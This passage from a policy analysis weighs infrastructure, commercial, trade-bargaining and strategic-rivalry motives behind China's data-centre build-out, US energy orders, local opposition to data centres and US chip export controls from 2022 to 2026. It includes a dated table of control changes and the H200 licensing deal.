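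Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia a few hours' drive from Beijing, has a lot of this power. Developers plan to build nearly 90 data centres there, including some for Huawei and the video company Kuaishou, according to China Money Network (2026), which summarises a CNN report. The energy company Envision is building a campus that takes electricity directly from wind farms and stores it in batteries. Tenants have already booked the whole first phase.

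By mid-November 2026, Ulanqab's computing capacity had reached 220 exaflops, 85% more than a year earlier, and over 90% of it was for AI, according to People's Daily Online (2026). An *exaflop* (EFLOPS in Chinese statistics) is a quintillion calculations per second, roughly what 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at the precision Chinese carriers normally quote. Ulanqab therefore has nearly 8% of China's AI computing capacity, which was 2,592 exaflops at the end of September. The article also describes young people returning from jobs elsewhere to run data centres on former potato fields. The capacity figures are better evidence than these anecdotes, because state media have a strong incentive to choose such stories and data centres employ few people once they are built.

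All this fits the infrastructure motive. Inner Mongolia wanted industries to use its electricity long before anyone built AI data centres there. Its cheap power attracted aluminium smelters and Bitcoin miners, though the region banned the miners in 2021. The data centres exist alongside an older policy of sending power east. By November 2026 the region had exported more than a trillion kilowatt-hours through its ultra-high-voltage lines.

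But the west is not getting all the growth. National AI capacity rose by 146% in the year to September, much faster than Ulanqab's total, so many of the new chips must have gone elsewhere. In May, for example, an underwater data centre powered by offshore wind opened near Shanghai. Customers often still want their computing nearby, despite the planners' efforts to move it west.

Cheap electricity can also serve strategic rivalry, because it makes up for weaker chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips needed 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same output. Companies such as ByteDance had complained about the cost after Beijing discouraged them from buying from Nvidia. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting some data centres' power bills by up to half, but only for centres that used Chinese chips. These discounts are much better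 evidence of rivalry than the earlier ones, which provinces used to compete for tenants, because the provinces are now paying to offset the cost of a national chip policy.

Computing could use about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or 6% of China's consumption, according to Zhang Lin of the China Electricity Council, an industry association. Data centres would then need much more power than the amount that would otherwise be wasted. If governments kept building them in the west after the spare power ran out, they would be doing so for some reason other than using it up.

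### Idle centres and local officials

In July 2025 Reuters reported that many new data centres in remote regions were running at only 20–30% of capacity. It also counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Also in July, Xi asked officials at a conference on cities whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles.

Local officials had incentives to build data centres that few people would use. Their promotions depend partly on growth and investment, and a data centre counts towards both as soon as construction begins, whether or not anyone rents it. The property slump had also cut cities' income from land sales, so they were looking for other large projects. Any losses would come later and fall on state banks, state companies or the officials' successors.

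Many centres also did not meet customers' needs. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, developers rushed to build centres for companies training their own models, but after DeepSeek's release most companies could use an existing model. Demand shifted towards *inference*, the running of finished models, which works better close to users. Some centres were too small or mixed incompatible chips, and leading labs have little use for a remote site with a few hundred assorted processors.

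Beijing offered the capacity on unused chips for sale to anyone who wanted it, and it has not concentrated the country's compute in one or two labs. More than 10,000 business users have joined the marketplace on its national computing platform, according to Xinhua.

It is hard to tell how much capacity is still idle. In June, *China Plans $300 Billion Data Center Blitz To Challenge U.S. Dominance* (Prior, 2026) reported that some centres remained underused and that developers were said to have scrapped hundreds of projects. In September, Pan Helin, an adviser to the industry ministry, predicted that computing servers might be in short supply until 2030 (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026). Both may be right, since old, scattered centres can be half empty while customers wait for large modern ones.

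The ministry's plan still calls for building infrastructure "moderately" ahead of demand. Its target is 9,800 exaflops by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, which requires growth of about 44% a year, much slower than the current rate. Chinese planners often set targets they expect to beat, but this one does not suggest a rush to build.

### Rules on whose chips to use

In August 2025 Beijing told data centres to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese suppliers, according to Prior. By November it had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects. Developers of projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove any Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips they had already installed. NDTV Profit's *China Readying $295-Billion Blueprint To Power National AI Grid* also reports the ban in state-funded centres, citing Reuters.

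The 80% quota in the draft plan looks looser than a complete ban, which is odd in a plan that relies mainly on state money. This may be because the quota covers all the technology in a centre, including networking equipment and software, while the ban covers only AI chips. The drafters may also have left room for projects with private partners.

These rules fit the definition of strategic rivalry better than anything else in China's build-out. Like the pressure on labs to use domestic hardware, they mean accepting less computing for the money, and removing a chip already paid for is a pure loss.

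Ordinary industrial policy could also account for some of the same loss. Many governments protect a young industry until it can compete, and China has done so with products that no foreign country was withholding. Guaranteed orders help Chinese chipmakers improve, and some buyers can be very large. In August 2026, according to state television, a supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou began running a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips.

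Beijing's response when foreign chips become available again can help separate the two motives. A government that only wanted to develop an industry might let its best companies buy Nvidia chips while its own chipmakers caught up. In 2026 Beijing allowed DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip from an earlier generation, but shipments to China had not begun by June. In late November three agencies published a roadmap to 2030 that again called for advances in domestic chips (*China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026)). Beijing therefore seems willing to make exceptions for a leading lab, but not to give up its aim of independence.

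### How Chinese and American spending compare

The NDRC's forecast, which includes China's private companies, works out at about $118 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the $725 billion that the four largest American spenders planned for 2026. The forecast equals about 0.6% of China's GDP, compared with more than 2% in the United States. The draft plan's $295 billion over five years is $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the American figure, but that comparison overstates the gap, mainly because it leaves out China's private companies.

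Even the larger Chinese figure is not like for like:

- The American total covers all the capital spending of four companies, including Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries. It leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and many smaller builders.
- Building costs less in China, where labour and components are cheaper and local governments help.
- American companies pay high prices for Nvidia's chips, which partly reflect its profit margins. Chinese buyers of domestic chips may pay less, but they also get less computing from each chip.
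- Chinese grid companies pay for most new power lines from a separate budget, while some American companies are paying for their own power plants.
- The American figure is for one year of very fast growth, and the Chinese figures are averages for five years.

Measures of computing power disagree even more. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has a 16-fold lead. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, credits China with about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States with 31% (Qian and Liu, 2025, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*). The academy's figure is older, and the academy can count centres at home much more thoroughly than centres abroad. Its figure is also hard to reconcile with the two countries' spending, or with Chinese companies' complaints about a shortage of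 chips.

Counts of data centres are the least useful measure. The Stanford AI Index lists 5,427 in the United States and 449 in China, but China Telecom alone claims twice that many. Counts also give a small server hall the same weight as Colossus 2.

The gap in compute, 16 to one, can be larger than the gap in annual spending, about six to one, because American companies have been spending heavily for longer and can buy better chips. A lack of access to the best chips holds China back more than a lack of money does. Beijing could borrow more, although local government debt makes that harder than it used to be, but Washington does not allow the sale of those chips to China, and China cannot yet make equivalents. China's lower spending is therefore weak evidence that its leaders care less about the competition.

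## Does AI competition drive US energy policy, or serve to justify it?

American companies can buy the best chips and raise huge sums, but they often wait years for electricity. Energy policy has therefore become part of AI policy, and federal officials regularly cite AI, and sometimes China, to justify new energy measures. That justification is convincing for the rules on connecting data centres to the grid, but much less so for the support for coal. Trump was already trying to keep coal plants open in 2018, when few people worried about AI's demand for power.

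### The orders and the reasons for them

Six days before he left office, Joe Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for very large AI data centres. In the order, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), he put national security first and argued that building AI at home would help keep powerful systems away from adversaries. The order also required developers to match their electricity use with clean power. In the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), he said the plan would also speed up the move to clean energy. Biden had promised carbon-free electricity by 2035 in his 2020 campaign, so AI gave him another reason to pursue a goal he already had.

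Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025) begins with the needs of manufacturing, transport, agriculture and defence. E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* emphasises the demands of a booming technology industry, but notes that Trump had promised during the campaign to declare an emergency over rising energy costs. He had set "energy dominance" as a goal in a speech in North Dakota in May 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released.

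The emergency also served purposes unrelated to AI. According to the Federal Register, the first order that later referred to it imposed tariffs on Canada in February 2025. Others cover the grid, reactor testing and, in February 2026, the purchase of coal power for the armed forces.

The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run in an emergency. Earlier administrations mostly used this power for short periods during storms and heatwaves. In May 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open eight days before it was due to close. He renewed the order every 90 days and issued similar ones for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, citing the risk of regional shortages. Campbell's owner put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September 2025, which electricity customers across much of the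 Midwest have to pay.

Trump's first administration had tried much the same thing. In 2017 his energy secretary, Rick Perry, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, to raise payments to plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, most of which were coal or nuclear. The commissioners rejected the idea unanimously, although Trump had appointed four of the five. In 2018 officials drafted a plan to use the same emergency power that Wright later used. They argued then that the grid had to withstand attacks and extreme weather.

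Both parties also wanted more nuclear power before AI became the reason for it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing, and Biden set a goal of adding 200 gigawatts by 2050. In May 2025 Trump raised the goal to 400 gigawatts in total, about four times current capacity, and told regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months. One of his four nuclear orders asked the Energy Department to treat some AI data centres at its sites as defence facilities. AI companies mainly gave the nuclear industry customers willing to pay high prices for its power, which it had lacked.

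AI had more influence on the July 2025 order on data-centre permits. The order directed the commerce secretary to start an initiative offering large projects financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output, according to Ballotpedia's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It also revoked Biden's order. Both presidents wanted data centres on federal land, but Biden tied them to clean energy, while Trump's order favoured gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power.

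In October 2025 Wright directed FERC to write rules for connecting electricity users above 20 megawatts to the transmission network, and asked for a final decision by 30 April 2026. States had mostly handled such connections until then. He proposed faster reviews for users who agreed to cut consumption when the grid was under strain. No earlier administration had pursued anything similar, and demand from data centres is the obvious explanation.

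By early 2026 the administration was focusing more on household bills. In January it joined several governors in urging PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, to hold an auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants. In March large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power they needed. The congressional elections due in November probably influenced these steps more than anything China had done.

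| Measure | Main reason given | Was this the aim before the AI boom? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI infrastructure order, January 2025 | National security and clean energy | Clean power, yes; data centres on federal land, no |
| National energy emergency, January 2025 | Too little affordable energy for industry and defence | Yes, for oil, gas and coal |
| Orders keeping coal plants open, from May 2025 | Risk of regional shortages | Yes; Trump's officials tried in 2017 and 2018 |
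| Nuclear orders, May 2025 | Energy security, AI and defence | Yes, in both parties |
| Data-centre permits, July 2025 | Faster building for AI | Faster permits, yes; special help for data centres, no |
| Rules for large users, October 2025 | Faster connection for data centres and factories | No |
| Pressure on technology companies to pay for power, early 2026 | Household bills | Cheaper power, yes; charging data centres for it, no |

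The government's treatment of wind and solar power is the best evidence that AI did not decide its choice of fuels. *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, notes that the emergency order leaves both out of its definition of energy. Yet federal statisticians expected solar, batteries and wind to provide 93% of the generating capacity added in 2025. That July, Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar, and in December the Interior Department halted five offshore wind farms already under construction. One of them was to supply Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

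The administration's supporters say data centres run day and night, so they need power that doesn't depend on the weather. This is a fair reason to build gas and nuclear plants, but it doesn't explain why the administration stopped wind farms that were nearly finished. Officials cited interference with military radar, and courts soon let work resume. A government whose main fear was losing an AI race to China would have taken electricity from any source that could provide it quickly.

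### How much electricity data centres will need

Data centres' demand for electricity is growing, even if politicians use that fact selectively. American data centres used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre. The laboratory expected them to use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. The range is wide because nobody knows how many AI chips companies will install or how hard they will run them. The International Energy Agency forecast in April 2025 that American data centres would use about 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024.

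Utilities have raised their forecasts much faster. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that adds them up, found that in 2022 utilities expected peak demand to grow by 23 gigawatts over five years. That forecast had risen to 128 gigawatts by 2024 and 166 by late 2025. PJM alone forecast 32 gigawatts of growth between 2024 and 2030, and attributed 30 of them to data centres.

Some of this demand will never appear, because developers often ask several utilities to power the same project, then build wherever they get power first. By late 2025, large users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice its record demand. Grid Strategies itself estimated from likely chip sales that utilities were overestimating data centres' needs by about 25 gigawatts.

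Forecasts of data centres' electricity use have been wrong in both directions. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that consumption could nearly double by 2011, but it grew far more slowly. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected hardly any growth to 2020, and a few years later AI servers had pushed consumption up sharply. This uncertainty matters because a power plant lasts for decades, and if the demand doesn't come, other customers may have to pay for it.

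### Why grid connections hold up construction

A company can build a data centre in about two years, but connecting it to the grid may take much longer. The developer asks the local utility for power, and engineers model whether the existing lines, substations and power plants could supply the site on the worst day of the year. If not, the utility has to design upgrades, get permission for new lines and order transformers, which can take two to four years to arrive. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, has told some of its largest customers to expect waits of up to seven years.

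New power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. At the end of 2024 the Berkeley laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage in that queue, more than all the capacity already operating in the country. Projects that opened in 2023 had typically waited about five years. Some AI companies avoid both queues by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but turbine manufacturers have already sold much of their production for years ahead.

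A grid can also take on more load without new plants, because operators size it for a few extreme hours each year. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the American system could supply about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25% over the year, mostly in those hours. This is why Wright's proposal to FERC rewarded flexible users. Using this spare capacity is much quicker than building plants, though a company with expensive chips loses money whenever they stand idle.

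### OpenAI's "electron gap"

In October 2025 OpenAI warned the White House science office of an "electron gap" with China. It said that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and urged the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year. Most of the new capacity in both countries was solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum, so China's reliance on them does not undermine the comparison.

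The comparison exaggerates how much of the difference concerns AI. China's electricity consumption rose by more than 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, over three times what all American data centres used in 2023. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars accounted for most of the increase. An Asia Times commentary, published in Arabic by the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, says China is short of chips while the United States is short of grid connections and permits.

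OpenAI would also have gained from the remedies it proposed. It asked the government to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment such as transformers. Nine days later its finance chief made the remark about federal guarantees that she soon withdrew. The power shortage would be a problem for OpenAI even without competition from China, but that competition was a more persuasive argument for public help than the company's own costs.

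### Local opposition

*Whose AI?* (Roth, 2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre near them, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Only 53% opposed having a nuclear power plant nearby. Opinion was more favourable in a Harvard and MIT poll mentioned in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), where 40% supported local data centres and 32% opposed them.

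Repeated polls by the same organisation give a better idea of the trend, and they show opposition to data centres rising fast. Heatmap, a climate news site, found voters evenly split in August 2025, but 71% opposed and 21% in support by May 2026 (Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). A University of Pennsylvania survey found 61% opposed in August 2026, up 12 points since the spring (Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*).

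At least 54 towns and counties had already passed data center moratoriums by May 2026, and legislators in at least 12 states had proposed statewide ones, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that promotes cryptocurrency. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who beat Governor Greg Abbott in November, has called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

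On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. The widely reported result, that opponents won 44 of 45 counted votes, is accurate as an early tally. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), citing the Ohio Capital Journal, gives the same count, with two results outstanding. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 victories in 41 measures. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, uses Ballotpedia's total for the whole year, 46 out of 47.

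The trackers probably differ in what they count as one measure, since places such as Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four separate zoning changes. All three totals include only one defeat for the opponents, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. The opponents won in Wilmington because voters rejected changes that would have allowed data centres, not because they approved new limits. Some measures were also mild, such as a 180-day pause. Opponents often chose where to hold these votes, so the near-unanimous results are weaker evidence of national opinion than the polls.

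Ohio had the most ballot measures on data centres. Trenton limited data centres to 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote, and Perry approved restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Residents told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, noise, water use and secrecy. In Piqua, voters banned data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project. Trump had said that communities rejecting data centres would end up "backwards and poor", which is an argument about local prosperity rather than competition with China.

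Data centres also affected bigger races. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and in an NBC exit poll 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, the answers may mostly reflect worries about AI in general.

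The results fit poorly with the infrastructure explanation. Ohio's Chamber of Commerce expects $40 billion of investment in data centres by 2030, but the people who would live near them would rather do without the investment. Governments may still want the growth, but they can no longer assume that voters do. The restrictions will probably have little effect on approved projects, and owners of existing data centres could charge higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors.

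### Claims that China is behind the opposition

In March 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said China and Russia might be turning Americans against data centres, but that he wasn't sure (Broadband Breakfast, *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S*, 2026). By early June he and his colleagues were claiming "strong evidence" of foreign influence (E&E News, *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*). Their letter relied on reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power The Future, a group that campaigns for fossil fuels (TechRadar, *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment*).

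The best evidence of Chinese activity came six days after the letter, in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts that wrote comments and comic strips blaming data centres for high electricity prices. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans and probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. Most of their posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that they had spread. Its finding that the campaign failed is especially credible because OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opponents of data centres.

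In August, Elon Musk's social network X reported a suspected Chinese network of 200,000 accounts, of which only 200, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy. Musk also owns a large AI business. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, from researcher Renée DiResta's newsletter Agents of Influence, explains that a platform can often tell which country accounts operate from without knowing who directs them or whether they changed anyone's mind.

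Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats, counted around 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, or about four a day. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly all of Alethea's examples repeated work by American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure any effect.

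The Bitcoin Policy Institute makes the boldest claim, which concerns organisers rather than social media. Its report *China-Aligned 'Ground Game' Stalled or Blocked $23.6 Billion in American AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes 21 campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American Marxist party. Some of the party's leaders also lead groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai with reported ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The institute admits that public records cannot show who funds most of the American party's activism.

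By the institute's own figures, the party was involved in only ten moratoriums, fewer than one in five of those passed by May. In some campaigns it was one member of a coalition. The institute also describes $2 billion of "foreign billionaire dark money", but the billionaires are Swiss and British, and the sum covers their American advocacy grants in general.

Independent researchers have found little to support the larger claims. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more interested in promoting China's own data centres (KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026)). He could not rule out secret payments to activists but thought China had no need to make them. Even Senator Tom Cotton, who asked the Justice Department to investigate, conceded that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs.

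The operations that OpenAI and X found are modest evidence of strategic rivalry on the Chinese side, because a government earns no revenue by paying people to complain about American power prices. But the operations were cheap and too small to explain a change in the views of tens of millions of people.

In the United States, the claim has mostly helped people with a stake in construction. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality, is the lead investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah. In May he said that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. One of them, a non-profit, had an annual income of about $200,000. He later admitted that he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit. After the president of Utah's Senate raised concerns about the project, O'Leary agreed to shrink it to a quarter of its original size.

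## Do US chip controls follow security, commerce or trade bargaining?

Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips, largely because the US government restricts what American firms can sell them. The government's reasons for these controls have changed over time. From 2022 to 2024 it acted mostly on security grounds, and American chipmakers lost sales. In 2025 it reversed several controls during trade talks with China and after months of lobbying by Nvidia. In November 2026 it put security first again with a broad rule released four days before Trump met Xi Jinping.

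Trade bargaining means using a control as something to give up in return for a concession. It is compatible with all three explanations, because a government can bargain for security, sales or cheaper minerals. The clearest sign of it is a control that changes with the trade talks even though the chips are just as useful to an army.

### Deny China chips, or keep it dependent on them?

American officials who want to stay ahead of China disagree about whether to sell it chips. Jake Sullivan argued against selling them in September 2022. Earlier governments had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, used his phrase to explain its new rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

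The opposing theory is that China should depend on American chips. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's hardware and CUDA, the software for programming it, Huawei has less money to improve its own chips, and Washington can still cut off the supply later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the theory's best-known advocate, argued in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that America is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that Americans should always get the best chips first, and more of them than anyone else.

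If Washington wanted to deny China advanced chips, it would block even profitable sales and close each loophole as Chinese companies found it, regardless of trade talks. It would also have to accept that Chinese chipmakers gained a protected home market. If it wanted to keep China dependent on US chips, it would allow steady sales of second-best chips at low prices and avoid sudden bans, which give Chinese buyers a reason to find other suppliers.

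The commercial motive and the dependence theory could both explain why the US allows chip sales, but a tax on those sales helps to tell them apart. A government trying to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia would have little reason to impose one, since it makes Huawei's chips look cheaper.

### The controls since 2022

BIS mainly judges chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion calculations a chip does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

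The 2022 rules restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 for computing performance and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800. In 2023 BIS stopped counting connection speed, so Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. The H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China, matches the H100's score and has more memory.

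| Date | Change | Official reason | Just before | Lobbying | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools sold to China | Military use | Letters to US chipmakers in August | Little in public | Strategic rivalry |
| October 2023 | Wider limits, covering the H800 and Chinese firms' foreign units | Closing loopholes | Nvidia's redesigned chips; a Huawei phone with a Chinese-made chip | Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, against | Strategic rivalry |
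| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more tools; 140 companies blacklisted | Slowing China's military AI | Trump's election victory | Toolmakers, against | Strategic rivalry |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences and quotas for most countries | Keeping chips from malicious users while supplying trusted ones | Last week of Biden's term | Nvidia and Oracle, against | Strategic rivalry |
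| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | New tariffs; China's first rare-earth controls | Nvidia, against | Strategic rivalry, perhaps with trade pressure |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule withdrawn | Burden on US firms; offence to friendly countries | Tariff truce in Geneva; Trump's Gulf trip | Nvidia and Oracle, for | Commerce |
| May–July 2025 | Chip-design software blocked, then released | None published | Dispute over rare-earth shipments; then a deal in London | Software firms, against the block | Trade bargaining |
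| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Several, from different officials | London deal; Huang's meeting with Trump | Nvidia, for | Commerce and trade bargaining |
| August 2025 | Government to get 15% of H20 revenue | A return for taxpayers | Another meeting between Huang and Trump | Nvidia, for a smaller share | Commerce |
| September–November 2025 | Affiliates rule issued, then suspended for a year | Stopping blacklisted firms from using subsidiaries | Trade talks in Madrid; then China's wider rare-earth controls | Exporters, against | Security, then trade bargaining |
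| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed, with a 25% charge | Jobs, taxpayers and the US technology industry | Trump–Xi summit in Busan | Nvidia, for | Commerce |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese firms' foreign units need licences | Clarifying a 2023 rule | Trump–Xi summit in Beijing | Unclear | Strategic rivalry |
| September 2026 | Trade truce extended to 10 January 2027 | Stable relations | Trump–Xi summit in Washington | Unclear | Trade bargaining |
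| November 2026 | Licences for renting computing power to Chinese firms and for chips sent to five countries | Stopping evasion of the controls | Republican election losses; investigations of Nvidia | Treasury and members of Congress, for | Strategic rivalry |

### What the early controls cost

The October 2022 controls are the strongest evidence of strategic rivalry in American chip policy. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified them by the military uses of high-end chips. They came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so officials were not reacting to the AI boom it started. Washington was also not negotiating a trade deal with China in which it could bargain with the controls.

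The policy was immediately costly for American companies. BIS had reportedly already told some US makers of AI chips to restrict exports to China, according to the law firm Fenwick. Nvidia warned that its letter from BIS could cost it $400 million in sales in a single quarter, about 7% of its expected revenue. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking tools, expected to lose $2–2.5 billion in 2023.

It's easier to put security first when it costs $400 million in sales than when it costs many billions, and China brought Nvidia about $17 billion in revenue in the year to January 2025. But Biden's officials tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, when the chips were already far more valuable. The heads of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington in July 2023 to argue against more restrictions, and BIS imposed them three months later.

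The Diffusion Rule was the broadest of Biden's controls. It would have exempted close allies, limited sales to most other countries and kept the ban on China. According to trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to keep the technology from malicious users while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Trump's officials withdrew the rule two days before companies had to start complying, saying it would have stifled American innovation and treated friendly countries as second-class, much as Nvidia had argued.

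### The reversals of 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, because the chips might end up in a supercomputer there. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on H20s it could no longer sell. Three months later the government reversed the decision (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), although the chip was just as useful in a supercomputer as before.

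Officials gave different reasons for the reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip. Howard Lutnick linked it to a deal on rare-earth magnets. David Sacks argued that banning the H20 would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Trump later called the chip obsolete. Huang had met Trump a few days before Nvidia announced the reversal.

Trade talks and lobbying both preceded Washington's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, so their effects are hard to separate. But the choice of what to allow hints at the role of lobbying. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese negotiators wanted easier access to high-bandwidth memory, which China needs to make its own AI chips. Washington kept its ban on that memory but allowed the H20, a finished chip that Nvidia wanted to sell. If this was a bargaining concession, it suited Nvidia better than it suited Beijing.

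Money explains the revenue share better than security does, because a payment doesn't make a chip less dangerous. Trump said he had asked for 20% of the H20 sales and Huang had talked him down to 15%. The arrangement also raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Trade bargaining is clearest in the controls that barely involved Nvidia. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department ordered the main sellers of chip-design software to stop supplying China. It let them resume in early July, after negotiators in London had agreed on rare earths. In September BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China widened its rare-earth controls ten days later. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, each side suspended its measure for a year.

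### The H200 deal

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25%. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes how Nvidia had to ship the Taiwan-made chips through the United States, where the government could collect the money as an import tariff. This avoided a direct tax on exports.

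In January 2026 BIS wrote the policy into its rules. Officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming that they should refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- China and Macau could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports could not reduce supplies for American buyers.
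- Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips before shipment.
- Chinese customers had to follow export rules, including checks on who would use the chips.

Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Kessler's reason is close to the dependence theory, but the terms of the sales don't fit it well, because the tariff makes the chips more expensive and the cap limits how many Chinese developers could come to rely on them. Taxpayers did not gain much either, since Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to October 2026, and 25% of that would be $600 million.

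Nvidia also influenced the details. According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and Teter then explained the Chinese companies' edits to US officials (Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026)).

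It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits, and it says it routinely discusses conditions with licence applicants. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. A department acting mainly on security grounds would have less reason to hurry.

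### Beijing's refusal and the chips that arrived

Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Washington allowed them. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the chip had security flaws, which Nvidia denied. In August officials advised companies not to buy it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before it needed a licence, and about $50 million in the quarter to October.

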